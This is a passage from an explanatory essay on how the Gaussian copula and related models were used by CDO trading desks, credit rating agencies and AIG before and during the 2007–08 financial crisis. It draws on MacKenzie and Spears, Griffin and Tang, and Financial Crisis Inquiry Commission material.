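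Desks dealt with the skew by giving each tranche its own correlation. This let the model match every price exactly, but it contradicted the model's assumption that a single correlation applied to all tranches. Before the crisis, one quant called the model "an elaborate interpolation", meaning a way of drawing a curve through prices the market had already set.

### The days when no correlation fitted

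The first serious trouble came in May 2005. By selling many middle tranches to clients, banks had in effect bought a lot of protection against losses on those tranches, and they would lose money if the price of that protection fell. They passed some of this risk on to hedge funds, which bought protection on middle tranches and sold protection on the lowest tranche, taking in more than they paid out. The funds chose the amounts so that a general rise or fall in the risk of default would leave them about even.

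They were still exposed to trouble at one or two companies, which would hurt the lowest tranche and hardly affect the middle one. On May 5, 2005, Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk. Interviewees said that one large hedge fund then decided to close its position by buying protection on the lowest tranche and selling it on the middle one. This moved both prices against everyone else with the same trade, and prices moved further as others tried to get out.

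On some days in this "correlation crisis" the standard model stopped working, because no value of ρ would reproduce the market prices. Several hedge funds and some banks lost large sums, but there was no spectacular bankruptcy and the press hardly covered the crisis. People disagree about whether the traders had trusted the model too much. A banker told the Financial Times that people had thought the models "almost infallible". An interviewee told MacKenzie and Spears in January 2007 that nobody was that stupid, and that everyone knew the hedge only worked if nothing else changed. He may have been speaking with hindsight, but correlation trading was based on the assumption that correlations move.

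Li wondered whether the model or the market was at fault. European tranches had also become hard to fit, although investors there were less worried about car makers. Li told Puccetti and Scherer that he suggested a trader in London sell protection on the lowest tranche and buy it on the middle one, and that the trader made more than $10 million within a few days. This is Li's own account of his own model, but it illustrates that a model's failure to match a price doesn't prove the price is right.

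After the summer of 2007 the failures were much more frequent, and they affected the super-senior tranche. Desks assumed that creditors of a failed company would always recover 40 percent of their money, roughly the historical average. That assumption limits how much risk the model can assign to the super-senior tranche. If every company defaults, the pool loses 60 percent, and a tranche that bears all losses above 22 percent of the pool loses 38 of its 78 points, just under half. If each company has a 2 percent chance of default, that tranche's expected loss can't exceed about 1 percent, which it reaches only when ρ is 1. During the crisis, investors feared a general collapse so much that they paid more for protection than the model's price at any correlation.

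The quants fixed this by letting the recovery rate vary and fall in a bad economy. That raised the ceiling, and the model could match prices again, with a few exceptions.

### Why the desks kept a model they distrusted

MacKenzie and Spears drew on 114 interviews, 29 of them conducted before the summer of 2007, when interviewees had no crisis to explain away. Only eight of these early interviews were with quants, five of whom gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four disliked it, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth, a junior quant at a hedge fund, defended it but admitted that it underestimated extreme events. Five people is a small sample, and the events of 2005 may have influenced them. But the same complaints appear in the later interviews and in the trade press from before the crisis.

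Better alternatives existed by the second half of the decade, but MacKenzie and Spears found just one bank that had switched, and it was a minor player in the CDO market. They attribute this mostly to how traders were paid. Suppose a desk sells a client a ten-year contract for 100 that the bank's model values at 95. The desk could record a tenth of the difference as profit each year. Traders wanted to record all of it on the first day, because their bonuses depended on that year's profit and few of them would still be at the bank in ten years. One interviewee said that in the early years a single trade might produce $20 million of immediate profit.

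Auditors and regulators became stricter after the energy company Enron, which had booked profits of this kind indiscriminately, collapsed in 2001. To record the profit at once, a bank had to show that the numbers behind its valuation were observable and that it had hedged the contract. In the late 1990s banks had estimated correlations from share prices, which was easy to attack as a fudge. The implied correlation from the new index tranches was much more acceptable, in part because everyone calculated it with the same model. Interviewees said this was a major reason for creating the index tranche markets.

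Risk controllers almost always used the Gaussian copula to check hedges, so a trader with a different model would have appeared to be taking unauthorized risks. A service called Totem also checked the desks' prices each month. It asked them to price a set of imaginary CDOs and showed each desk how it compared with the others. The easiest way to get a result that pleased the accountants was to use the standard model with the usual inputs.

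One quant told interviewers that even if he invented a far better model, he could not make money with it, because other banks would still set prices with the old one and his correct hedges would show losses, perhaps for years. J.P. Morgan faced the same pressure. Its quants invented base correlation, but the bank didn't use the method for its own valuations until about a year later, after everyone else had adopted it. The first quant called the existing model "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss). If his bank could not record profits on the first day, he said, all its traders would leave for competitors.

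### Did the formula kill Wall Street?

Salmon argues that Li's formula reduced the risk of a pool to a single number, which allowed banks to turn almost anything into triple-A bonds. The CDO market grew from $275 billion in 2000 to $4.7 trillion in 2006. He also shows that experts had objected. The consultant Paul Wilmott wrote in 1998 that correlations between financial quantities were notoriously unstable, and the Stanford professor Darrell Duffie told the banks that called him that the copula was unsuitable for valuation or risk management.

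The desks where quants used the Gaussian copula daily did not lose enough money to bring down a bank. MacKenzie and Spears estimate that this takes a loss of $20 billion to $50 billion, and an interviewee in 2010 spoke of people on these desks losing a billion. He worked in the same business and had some reason to play down its losses, and MacKenzie and Spears don't check his figure against the banks' accounts. But it would have to be too low by a factor of twenty to change the conclusion. The losses that did bring down banks came from mortgage CDOs, which other departments usually handled and which rating agencies had assessed with simpler, related formulas.

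Salmon also seems to be wrong about a technical point on which much of his story depends. He writes that the formula used the prices of credit default swaps to calculate correlations, and so reflected only the few good years for which swap prices existed. Li instead describes using market prices to estimate the default risk of each company separately, and a model of share prices to estimate the correlation. MacKenzie and Spears likewise report that share prices were the usual source in the late 1990s. Swap and tranche prices did play a larger role once traders began working backward from them to find correlations, but that method developed in the market for company debt.

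Li had moved on to subprime mortgages a few years before the crisis. In 2018 he recalled that his team soon found new loans defaulting at three to seven times the rate of earlier ones, and calculated that if this continued, some bonds trading near their full value would be worth 30 or 40 cents on the dollar. The findings stayed within a small group. His account flatters him, but it doesn't fit the idea that his formula blinded everyone to the danger.

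Others have objected to the headline. Scientific American's *The Real, and Simple, Equation That Killed Wall Street*, a post on the magazine's former blog network, calls the story of clever people with math too simple. The introduction to a reprint of Salmon's article, Salmon (2012), blames quants and managers who misunderstood and misused the formula. That is closer to the evidence, although many of the quants seem to have understood it well. The part of the article that holds up best is a remark from Kai Gilkes, a former rating agency employee, that the danger came from every trader adopting the same model. Traders could not stop using the model because everyone else used it.

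### An error that everyone knew about

The software calculated the value of a tranche, the size of the hedge and, indirectly, the trader's profit. Its output was formally only advisory, and traders could adjust the correlations or refuse a trade. But they could not easily use another model, because accountants, auditors and risk controllers all checked the results against the Gaussian copula. Quants and managers who preferred another model had the authority to propose it, but could expect to lose money and staff if the bank adopted it.

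None of the interviewees described a coding error that mattered. Programs from different banks gave slightly different prices for the same correlation because each bank approximated the sums in its own way, and the differences were enough to spoil a deal. In 2004 J.P. Morgan tried to solve the problem by persuading the whole market to quote prices with Vasicek's formula, which gives everyone the same answer. Interviewees said the attempt failed in the United States because rival banks treated the formula as J.P. Morgan's own internal model and called it inaccurate. The important faults were model errors: the model used the same correlation for every pair of companies, made joint disasters too rare, and assumed a fixed recovery rate. It's harder to say whether paying people immediately for ten years of estimated profit was a misuse of the model, because accountants accepted the practice and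 the people who did it knew what they were doing.

People noticed the error early, consistent with the boundedness claim, but it went uncorrected because almost everyone who could have corrected it was better off with the standard.

Even so, the losses on these desks fell mainly on the banks and hedge funds that had made the trades, and they didn't threaten the financial system. This was probably due partly to the desks' habits, and had little to do with anyone fixing the model. The desks hedged their positions and compared them with market prices every day, so a loss showed up while it was still small enough to survive.

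The Gaussian copula stayed in use after the crisis, though the market for these contracts shrank. Quants patched the recovery rate because the alternative was to retrain traders, accountants and risk controllers. In 2018 Li said that banks were still using the copula for trading and that the major rating agencies were using it too. *Theoretical Problems in Credit Portfolio Modeling*, a set of slides by Li (2023), still describes the copula method as the current one. It points out that users build each company's curve separately from the rest of the market and then "claim" that the copula gives the companies' joint distribution.

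## Rating agencies' models for mortgage CDOs

A trading desk that priced tranches of company debt could compare its results with market prices every day. Buyers of mortgage CDOs rarely had market prices, because most of these bonds were never resold. They relied on ratings from Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. The banks that arranged the CDOs chose and paid the agencies.

Ratings limited which bonds many investors could buy. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011), which draws on 87 interviews and the agencies' technical papers, cites a survey in which 74 percent of US fund managers could not buy a bond below some minimum rating. Bank regulators relied on ratings too. A 2001 US rule required banks to hold five times as much capital against a mortgage bond rated BBB as against one rated AAA, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial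 Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress.

Turning BBB bonds into AAA ones was therefore worth a lot of money. In June 2006 an interviewee told MacKenzie that the CDO business consisted of making tranches that paid noticeably more than other bonds with the same rating and selling them to investors who had to go by ratings.

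### Two groups and two calculations

Each agency had one group for mortgage-backed securities and another for CDOs, and the mortgage group worked first. S&P's analysts tested whether an AAA tranche could survive the default rates of the Great Depression. They used a formula like the lenders' scoring models to estimate how much worse a particular pool would do than ordinary loans. In MacKenzie's example, if 10 percent of a benchmark pool would default in a depression, an AAA tranche of a risky subprime pool might have to survive defaults of 40 percent.

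Moody's analysts estimated the pool's average loss and how much the loss might vary around it. From these they calculated the expected loss on each tranche and compared it with a table of limits for each rating. For Aaa, the top rating, the expected loss over five years had to be under 0.0016 percent, or $16 on a $1 million bond. It's hard to see how anyone could estimate losses on subprime loans that precisely after about a decade of large-scale lending.

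The CDO group then rated the bonds made from these bonds, and it didn't look at the mortgages at all. Its program was a version of the Gaussian copula. S&P released CDO Evaluator in November 2001, Fitch released Vector in July 2003, and Moody's released CDOROM in May 2004. The calculation went roughly like this:

1. Enter the existing rating of every bond in the pool, and look up the default probability and the recovery rate that go with it.
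2. Choose a correlation for each pair of bonds.
3. Simulate the pool many times, and record the losses in each run.
4. Find the loss that the pool exceeds only as often as an AAA bond may default. Everything above that level can be AAA.

The default probabilities in step 1 were based on little data, because few mortgage bonds had ever defaulted. S&P scaled down its figures for company bonds. In the only test in the data, delinquencies on subprime loans doubled within six months in 2000 and stayed high for two years, but most investors lost nothing, even on tranches rated BBB. House prices kept rising throughout, so many borrowers in trouble could sell their homes.

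MacKenzie argues that this division of labor counted the benefits of diversification twice. A company's bond carries a lot of risk particular to that company, such as a failed product, and a pool of a hundred such bonds averages much of it out. But a mortgage bond already rests on thousands of loans, which the arrangers had spread across the country because the agencies penalized regional concentration. Local risks had mostly averaged out before the CDO group saw the bond. The remaining risk was a national slump, which pooling a hundred mortgage bonds does little to reduce. The CDO group nevertheless gave the pool credit for diversification, as it would have for company bonds.

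The agencies used a different method for CDOs made from tranches of company CDOs. One group was responsible for both layers, and it merged all the underlying company debts into a single pool and simulated that. This left much less profit in repackaging, and the market for these CDOs never grew nearly as large as the one for mortgage CDOs. Doing the same for mortgages would have meant merging the loan records of many pools, which MacKenzie's interviewees still thought impractical after the crisis. Some mortgage CDOs held pieces of other CDOs, which made the calculation very slow. Managers could also swap bonds in and out, which would have forced analysts to start again each time.

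### Why S&P chose 0.3

In its 2001 program, S&P set the correlation between two companies in the same industry at 0.3 and between companies in different industries at zero. An interviewee told MacKenzie that analysts chose 0.3 partly because it gave results similar to S&P's older method, which cut the ratings of any industry that made up too much of a pool. S&P then also used 0.3 for pairs of mortgage bonds, and 0.1 for bonds backed by different kinds of lending, such as mortgages and car loans. S&P had tried to estimate these figures statistically, but the same interviewee said there were too few defaults for a stable estimate.

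Moody's started from a correlation of 0.22 between two subprime bonds and added 0.1 if they came from the same year. Fitch seems to have used a much higher correlation, 0.55, but its program simulated one year at a time and treated the years as independent, which removed much of the added strictness. Fitch's share of CDO ratings also fell from about 65 percent before 2004 to about 15 percent in 2006 and 2007.

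MacKenzie doubts that S&P chose a low correlation to please its clients. Subprime mortgage bonds made up only 30 to 40 percent of the typical pool in 2001, so the correlation of 0.1 between different kinds of lending was at least as important as the 0.3 between subprime bonds, and the 0.1 was higher than Moody's later estimates. One estimate of the correlation between losses on different mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002 was 0.06, which made 0.3 look cautious. By 2004, however, many CDOs held three-quarters or more of their assets in subprime bonds, so 0.3 applied to most pairs in the pool.

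Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency tried simulating the underlying mortgages directly. They found a correlation of about 0.8 between BBB tranches. This makes sense because the tranches are thin, and similar pools in the same slump will tend to lose their middle tranches at about the same time. The specialists never wrote up the work because they thought their method was crude and because they weren't responsible for rating mortgage CDOs.

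### Wrong correlation or wrong default rate

Both inputs, the correlation and the default probability, were to blame. Suppose a tranche starts to lose money when more than 20 percent of a very large pool defaults. The large-pool formula from the section on trading desks gives the chance of this, and the last column gives the chance for a safer tranche that starts to lose money only when more than 50 percent defaults.

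| Default probability p | Correlation ρ | More than 20% of the pool defaults | More than 50% of the pool defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.7 | 8% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 40% | 6% |
| 20% | 0.7 | 32% | 16% |

For the first tranche, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 doubles the risk, and raising the default probability from 5 to 20 percent multiplies it by about ten. The same increase in correlation multiplies the safer tranche's risk by about eighteen, but a wrong default probability still has a larger effect there.

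The agencies' default probabilities were wrong by much more than a factor of four. MacKenzie compares the figures in CDO Evaluator with what happened to US subprime bonds issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Rating of the mortgage bond | Three-year default probability in CDO Evaluator, June 2006 | Share in default by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
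| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% |

One slump can't prove that 0.488 percent was a bad estimate of the average default rate, though, because high correlation produces rare years when most of the pool defaults. If p is 0.488 percent and ρ is 0.3, the chance that more than 56 percent of the bonds default is about 1 in 3 million. If ρ is 0.8, it is about 1 in 660, which is still unlikely but possible.

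The two errors can also be compared by how much of a CDO each made AAA. Suppose that the pool consists of BBB bonds, that defaulted bonds return nothing, and that the AAA tranche is allowed a 0.008 percent probability of failing. With S&P's default probability and a correlation of 0.3, about 73 percent of the CDO can be AAA, close to the 76 percent in the Inquiry Commission's sketch of a typical CDO of this kind. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the share to about 45 percent, and 0.8 would reduce it to about 4 percent. If the correlation stays at 0.3 but the default probability is 5 percent, about 31 percent can be AAA. So either error alone could account for most of the AAA tranche. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB mortgage bonds unprofitable, which is plausible given these figures.

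### What slicing does to a small error

Coval and colleagues measured how sensitive ratings are to this kind of mistake. They used their simulated CDO, built from the middle slices of 40 pools, and changed one input at a time, re-rating everything while keeping the slices fixed. They started with a default probability of 5 percent and a correlation of 0.20 inside each pool.

| Input changed | Middle slice of a pool | Middle slice of the CDO | Senior slice of the CDO |
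|---|---|---|---|
| None | BBB− | AAA | AAA |
| Default probability 7.5% | B+ | BBB− | AAA |
| Default probability 10% | CCC | too low to rate | AAA |
| Default probability 12.5% | CC | too low to rate | B− |
| Correlation inside each pool 0.4 | BB− | B+ | AAA |
| Correlation inside each pool 0.6 | B+ | C | AAA |

An error of 2.5 percentage points in the default probability would lower the loans' rating by only two steps, from BB+ to BB−, but would lower the CDO's middle slice from AAA to the lowest investment grade. If the true default probability is 10 percent, that slice loses half of its expected payments, while an ordinary pool's middle slice loses 8 percent and its senior slice loses 0.01 percent.

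Part of the cause is that the grades are narrow. The ten investment grades cover historical default rates from only 0.02 to 0.75 percent a year, so a small error can cross several of them. Misjudging one company by half a percentage point does little harm, but when an agency misjudges every loan in 40 pools in the same direction, the errors don't cancel, and they lead to large losses in the thin slices.

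The last column makes the senior slice look safer than real ones were, because the correlation between the pools is zero in every row, which leaves out the possibility of a national slump. Coval and colleagues think the agencies could have avoided much of the trouble by treating the inputs as uncertain and averaging over a range of values, which would have produced far fewer AAA bonds.

They also point out a problem that a perfect model would not have solved. A rating describes how likely a bond is to default, but not in what economic conditions. A company can default in good times through its own mistakes, while the senior tranche of a big pool defaults only when the whole economy is doing badly, which is also when investors most need the money. Investors should have demanded a higher return for that risk, but rating both kinds of bond on the same scale made it easy to overlook.

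### Ratings more generous than the model

A rating committee made the final decision and could depart from the program. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied how often this happened, using records from one of the three agencies (unnamed) on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each CDO, they compared the share the agency's model would have allowed to be AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA.

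They first checked that the agency's model was a normal one by writing their own simple Gaussian copula simulation. Its AAA shares were similar to the model's, with a correlation of 0.82. The AAA shares in the agency's actual ratings had a correlation of only 0.49 with the model's. The AAA tranche was larger than the model's result in 84 percent of cases, and on average the excess was 12.1 percent of the whole CDO.

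The agency raised the AAA share most for the CDOs that did worst in the model. In the bottom fifth, the model supported an average AAA share of 42.6 percent, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the top fifth, the model supported 85.3 percent and the agency added almost nothing. Most AAA tranches therefore ended up a similar size, whatever was in the pool. The manager's experience, insurance and other protections for investors didn't explain the additions. CDOs with larger additions suffered more downgrades by July 2009, so the model was a better guide than the ratings.

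Griffin and Tang also found that the agency gave AAA ratings to CDOs that exceeded its published limit for AAA default risk. Only 1.4 percent of the AAA CDOs that closed before April 2007 met that limit, and more than nine in ten met only the limit for AA. Around April 1, 2007, new CDOs suddenly began to comply. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its own limits, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, and the 916 CDOs would have been worth about $86 billion less.

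These results show that people regularly overruled the model, mostly in the direction their clients wanted. They cover CDOs of several kinds, and they don't show that the model was right about mortgages. A CDO whose assets had mostly defaulted would have ruined a smaller AAA tranche too.

In later work with Jordan Nickerson, the same two economists found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, even though investors paid more for bonds with two AAA ratings. If arrangers had simply shopped around and used only the most generous agency, a second AAA rating should have been a sign of quality. Instead, when a competitor's model was more lenient, an agency tended to adjust its own result upward. Both agencies apparently relaxed their ratings under competitive pressure, and a buyer could not have detected this by comparing the two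 ratings.

### Building a pool to suit the program

Griffin and Tang report that arrangers had free access to the agencies' software and often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. Fitch offered its model as a spreadsheet that anyone could download. An arranger could therefore try different pools until one passed.

Suppose a bank wants to build a $500 million CDO from mortgage bonds rated BBB. Some of these bonds pay 1.5 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, and others pay 2.5 points above it because traders distrust the lender. The rating agency's program takes in each bond's rating, type and maturity, but not the market's opinion of the lender, so it allows the same AAA tranche for either set. The riskier bonds bring in an extra $5 million a year. An arranger can also profit from any other risk the program leaves out, and one who keeps replacing bonds in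 this way will end up with the worst pool the program will accept.

Some of the pool might not exist yet when the agency rated it. In that case Moody's modeled a set of identical bonds, based on the average rating, recovery rate and maturity that the manager had promised to keep. The manager could then buy any bonds as long as the pool met those averages.

There is some evidence that arrangers chose weaker bonds within each grade. Mortgage bonds that went into CDOs paid more interest when new than similarly rated bonds that didn't, and later performed considerably worse. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (2009), a Harvard College thesis on 735 mortgage CDOs, attributes the losses mostly to the poor mortgage bonds of 2006 and 2007, but also finds that the choice of underwriter mattered.

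Demand from CDOs also removed an older check on the ratings. Until the early 2000s, the buyers of BBB tranches were often specialists who asked for the loan records and took up to a week to study them. They could refuse to buy until the arranger changed the pool, and arrangers listened because BBB tranches were the hardest to sell. By 2006 CDOs were buying about 90 percent of new BBB tranches of subprime deals, and the time for analysis had often shrunk to less than a day. MacKenzie talked to CDO managers who tried to avoid the worst lenders. But managers had to buy something to fill their CDOs, and another interviewee said that managers wanted their fees.

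### How the ratings turned out

From 2000 to 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of bonds backed by home loans and $736 billion of CDOs made from these and similar bonds. It gave Aaa ratings to 90 percent of the mortgage bonds and 84 percent of the CDOs by value.

| Issued in 2006 | Moody's later downgraded | Failed to pay promised principal |
|---|---|---|
| Aaa mortgage bonds | about 80% | just under 10% |
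| Baa mortgage bonds | over 90% | over 80% |
| Aaa mortgage CDOs | over 90% | over 80% |
| Baa mortgage CDOs | over 90% | over 90% |

Baa is Moody's name for BBB. The top tranches of the CDOs failed about as often as the BBB bonds they were made from, so the second round of slicing protected almost no investors. But most top-rated mortgage bonds were still paying. MacKenzie's figure for AAA defaults is 0.10 percent, far below the Commission's figure of just under 10 percent. The samples and definitions differ, but by either figure the Depression test worked much better than the CDO models.

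Mortgage CDOs made later did worse. MacKenzie reports that about 30 percent of those from 2005 had declared an "event of default", which usually means that the pool had become worth less than the AAA bonds it was supposed to support. The figure was over 70 percent for those from the second half of 2006 and over 80 percent for those from 2007.

In 2008, Moody's lowered the structured bonds it downgraded by an average of 5.6 steps. When agencies revised company bond ratings during the recession and bankruptcies of 2000 to 2002, the average change was 1.8 steps downward.

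### Whether anyone could have known

The agencies' main defense is that the housing collapse surprised almost everyone. Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told the House of Representatives in October 2008 that "virtually no one" had anticipated it, whether homeowners, regulators or investors. He also denied misconduct and said the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had found no evidence that S&P lowered its standards to please issuers.

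This view has some merit. In 2005, the analysts discussed in the second section gave a fall in house prices a probability of 5 percent. Regulators tied capital rules to the ratings, and a committee of central banks concluded in 2005 that the conflict of interest in rating these bonds was no worse than in rating ordinary bonds. MacKenzie found no one who had clearly foreseen the effects of the 0.3 correlation assumption.

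But the defense explains too little. An AAA rating is supposed to hold up in an unlikely disaster, and most AAA mortgage bonds did in this one. Moody's introduced a newer model in 2003 for mortgages of better quality than subprime, and house prices in its 1,250 simulated economies rose by about 4 percent a year on average. Coval and colleagues recount that Fitch staff told an investment firm in March 2007 that their model assumed steadily rising prices. If prices fell by 1 or 2 percent for a long time, the staff said, the models would "break down completely" and the damage might reach AAA bonds. Fitch had therefore already considered the possibility of falling prices.

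The Moody's corporation also had a forecast from Moody's Economy.com, a subsidiary separate from the rating business. In October 2006 the subsidiary predicted that national house prices would probably fall in 2007, with crashes in nearly 20 metropolitan areas. In March 2007 the rating business tested a hypothetical CDO made entirely of subprime bonds. If a tenth of the bonds defaulted and the agency cut the ratings of the rest by four steps, it would have to downgrade every tranche. Moody's didn't present this as a forecast, and in April it still expected total losses of only 6 to 8 percent on the subprime loans of 2006. An index of BBB mortgage bonds had already fallen to 67 cents on the dollar by February 27.

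On July 10, 2007, Moody's downgraded 399 subprime tranches issued in 2006. S&P put 612 on watch the same day and downgraded 498 of them two days later. After July 10, Moody's rated another $51 billion of CDOs and gave Aaa to 88 percent of them. Ignorance of the housing market can't have been the reason for those later ratings.

An obvious alternative explanation is that the agencies relaxed their standards to earn fees. Moody's earned 44 percent of its 2006 revenue from structured products, more than from corporate bonds. Coval and colleagues quote an SEC report in which an analyst complained that their firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, but that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it." Griffin and Tang note that the SEC reviewed more than two million emails, and that a few embarrassing ones are weak evidence about a whole industry. The decline in standards for the mortgage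 bonds themselves was also fairly small. The part of a typical subprime deal below AAA shrank from about 24 to 19 percent, a minor change compared with the error in the default probabilities, which were wrong by a factor of 100.

The legal settlements are better evidence because the agencies agreed to the facts in them. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the US Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia, without admitting that it had broken the law. It acknowledged that it had based its decisions about testing and releasing updates to its CDO model at least partly on how they would affect its business with issuers. It also acknowledged that in 2007 it continued to issue and confirm high ratings even though people at the agency knew that many loans behind the bonds were delinquent and that losses were likely.

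In January 2017, Moody's settled with the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia for almost $864 million. It acknowledged using a more lenient standard for some products than the one it had published, without clearly telling the market. Griffin and Tang had found something very similar in an agency's records eight years earlier.

### Who decided, who knew and who paid

The software calculated how much of a CDO could be rated AAA, and investors and bank regulators acted on the result. Of the models covered so far, this one had the clearest procedure for a person to overrule it. Rating committees used that procedure, usually to make the AAA tranche larger. This weakens the case for calling the ratings an automation error, at least for the part of each AAA tranche that the committee added. The larger part came straight from the model, and investors who bought a CDO believing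 that AAA meant almost no risk had no say in either part.

Nobody has traced the failure of mortgage CDO ratings to a coding error. The coding error that Moody's admitted to in May 2008 affected a different product. The model errors were wrong inputs for default probabilities and correlation, and the use of a program outside its range, since it was designed for company debt and not mortgage bonds. Arrangers deliberately searched for bad pools that would pass, but this worked only because of these errors.

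Within the agencies, one group had the 0.8 figure, another had the house price forecast, and a third issued the ratings. MacKenzie thinks this separation explains much of the failure. CDOs of company debt support him, since the same agencies, under the same commercial pressure, did a better job on those when one group handled everything. The S&P settlement suggests that commercial pressure also mattered, because the people responsible for updating the model took into account the business the agency would lose by correcting it.

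The agencies lost revenue and their shares fell by about half, but bondholders bore the losses on mortgage CDOs, which the International Monetary Fund estimated at about $290 billion in October 2008. The failure ended when buyers stopped buying the CDOs. Moody's announced new key assumptions for rating them on December 11, 2008, about a year after the market had collapsed.

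## AIG's model for insuring the safest tranches

From 2003 many banks paid the insurer AIG to take over the risk of the super-senior tranches they had kept from their mortgage CDOs. AIG used a model to estimate that these tranches would almost never default. But its contracts also required it to hand over cash if the tranches only fell in price. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) reports that AIG lost $99.3 billion in 2008 and that the US government made up to $182.3 billion available to keep it from failing.

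### What AIG Financial Products sold

AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary with offices in Connecticut and London, sold the contracts. It had started selling credit default swaps in the late 1990s, at first on other kinds of debt. Tom Savage, a former executive there, told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that the models made the risk look "so remote that the fees were almost free money."

Buyers wanted AIG's promise because its own debt had the top rating until 2005. A bank that bought a swap from AIG could also hold less capital against the tranche. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of its final report, puts the fee at about 0.12 percent of the insured amount a year, or roughly $1.2 million a year for a $1 billion tranche.

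By the end of 2007 AIG had sold swaps on $527 billion of debt. Most of this was corporate loans and prime mortgages belonging to European banks, and that part hardly lost anything. The heavy losses came from $78 billion of swaps on "multi-sector" CDOs, which mixed subprime mortgage bonds with other debt. At a fee of 0.12 percent, these swaps would have earned AIG about $94 million a year.

AIG lost its top rating in the spring of 2005, after auditors found that it had manipulated its earnings. It sold more than half of its multi-sector swaps after that. ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011), a summary of the Commission's findings, reports that AIG sold $36 billion of these swaps in 2005 and completed 37 deals between September 2005 and July 2006. Subprime mortgages made up 93 percent of one of the CDOs.

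### How the model chose a safe level

Gary Gorton, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania who worked for AIG as a consultant, built the model. The clearest description of it comes from Forster (2010), in *Testimony of Andrew Forster Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, who ran the unit's trading in bonds and loans. The procedure went roughly like this:

1. Take the agencies' rating of every bond in the CDO, and lower some of the ratings as a precaution.
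2. Assume default rates from a recession worse than any since the Second World War, and assume that defaulted bonds return much less than usual.
3. Find the level of losses that the pool was very unlikely to exceed. The insured tranche had to start above it, at a point called the attachment point.
4. Add a further cushion.

If the model estimated the pool's losses in such a recession at 25 percent, for example, AIG might insure only losses beyond the first 30 percent.

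The deal then went to AIG's credit risk committee, which included the parent company's finance chief. Joseph Cassano, who ran AIG Financial Products from 2002 until early 2008, says in *Testimony of Joseph J. Cassano Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010) that the committee had to approve virtually every deal. According to the Commission, Cassano's unit was 99.85 percent confident that it would never suffer a real loss on the tranches. Gorton described his models to investors as "extremely simple," according to Newser's *Geek Squad's Models Missed Risks—and AIG Paid Price* (2008), which cites a Wall Street Journal investigation.

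This model was more cautious than the rating agencies' model, but it had two weaknesses. It started from the agencies' ratings, which were wrong by far more than a few precautionary downgrades could fix. And house prices had not fallen by almost a third in any postwar recession, so a recession "worse than the worst" of them could still be much too mild a test for mortgages.

### The cash AIG had to post

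A seller of credit default swaps can lose money even if the insured bond never defaults. When the bond looks riskier, protection on it becomes more expensive and the existing contract loses value for the seller. Many contracts require the seller to cover that loss at once by handing over collateral, which it gets back if the bond recovers.

AIG's contracts varied. Goldman Sachs, its largest customer, had 44 swaps on $17.09 billion of tranches, and AIG owed collateral once the tranches had lost more than 4 percent of their value. That allowance held only while AIG Financial Products kept a rating in the AA range. If the tranches fell to 90 cents on the dollar, the loss would be $1.71 billion, and AIG would owe collateral for the part above 4 percent, about $1.03 billion. If the rating agencies then downgraded AIG and the allowance disappeared, it would owe another $0.68 billion in collateral,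 even if nothing had happened to the mortgages.

Gorton's model estimated only the chance of default, and Forster confirms that it did not measure the tranches' market value. Salmon's *How AIG Failed* quotes the Journal's finding that AIG was aware of this gap. Cassano's lawyer, however, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in an October 2010 letter that the unit analyzed its cash needs every quarter, including what would happen if AIG lost its rating. He also wrote that it had about $50 billion of securities it could sell or use as collateral. Even if that is right, the analysis apparently had no effect on which swaps AIG sold. By September 2008 lenders were also uneasy about accepting AIG's securities, because most of what it offered them was tied to mortgages.

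Specialized competitors such as MBIA and Ambac also insured CDOs, but insurance rules forbade them to pay anything before an actual loss. AIG sold swaps, which did not count as insurance, so it could promise collateral and did not have to set aside reserves. According to Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011), the Commission thought events might have gone differently if state insurance regulators had been allowed to oversee the swaps.

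### From the first demand to the rescue

In July 2007 the Office of Thrift Supervision, AIG's federal regulator, briefly reviewed the swaps and concluded that the risk was too small to measure. A week later Goldman Sachs asked AIG for collateral. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, another chapter of the report, describes both events, and Goldman Sachs' *Responses to FCIC Requests* gives the amount requested as $1.8 billion.

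AIG disputed the figure. Cassano's lawyer says that Goldman had agreed to take $600 million by August 6. But other banks soon made demands too, and nobody could settle what the tranches were worth because they had stopped trading. In November Cassano told analysts that some banks valued a tranche at 55 or 65 cents on the dollar while others valued very similar ones at 90 or 95. The contracts allowed such disputes to be resolved by polling dealers, but according to Forster, by then there was no market for dealers to quote from.

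AIG had no model of its own for the tranches' market value when the collateral demands began. In September 2007 its staff chose one developed by Moody's and spent months adapting it. In February 2008 the auditors rejected an adjustment that had made the losses look much smaller. AIG reported a 2007 loss of $11.5 billion on its swaps, and Cassano left his post.

McDonald and Paulson give the totals for all the banks with multi-sector swaps in the last months, in billions of dollars.

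| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral AIG had posted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | 15.8 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| September 12 | 23.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
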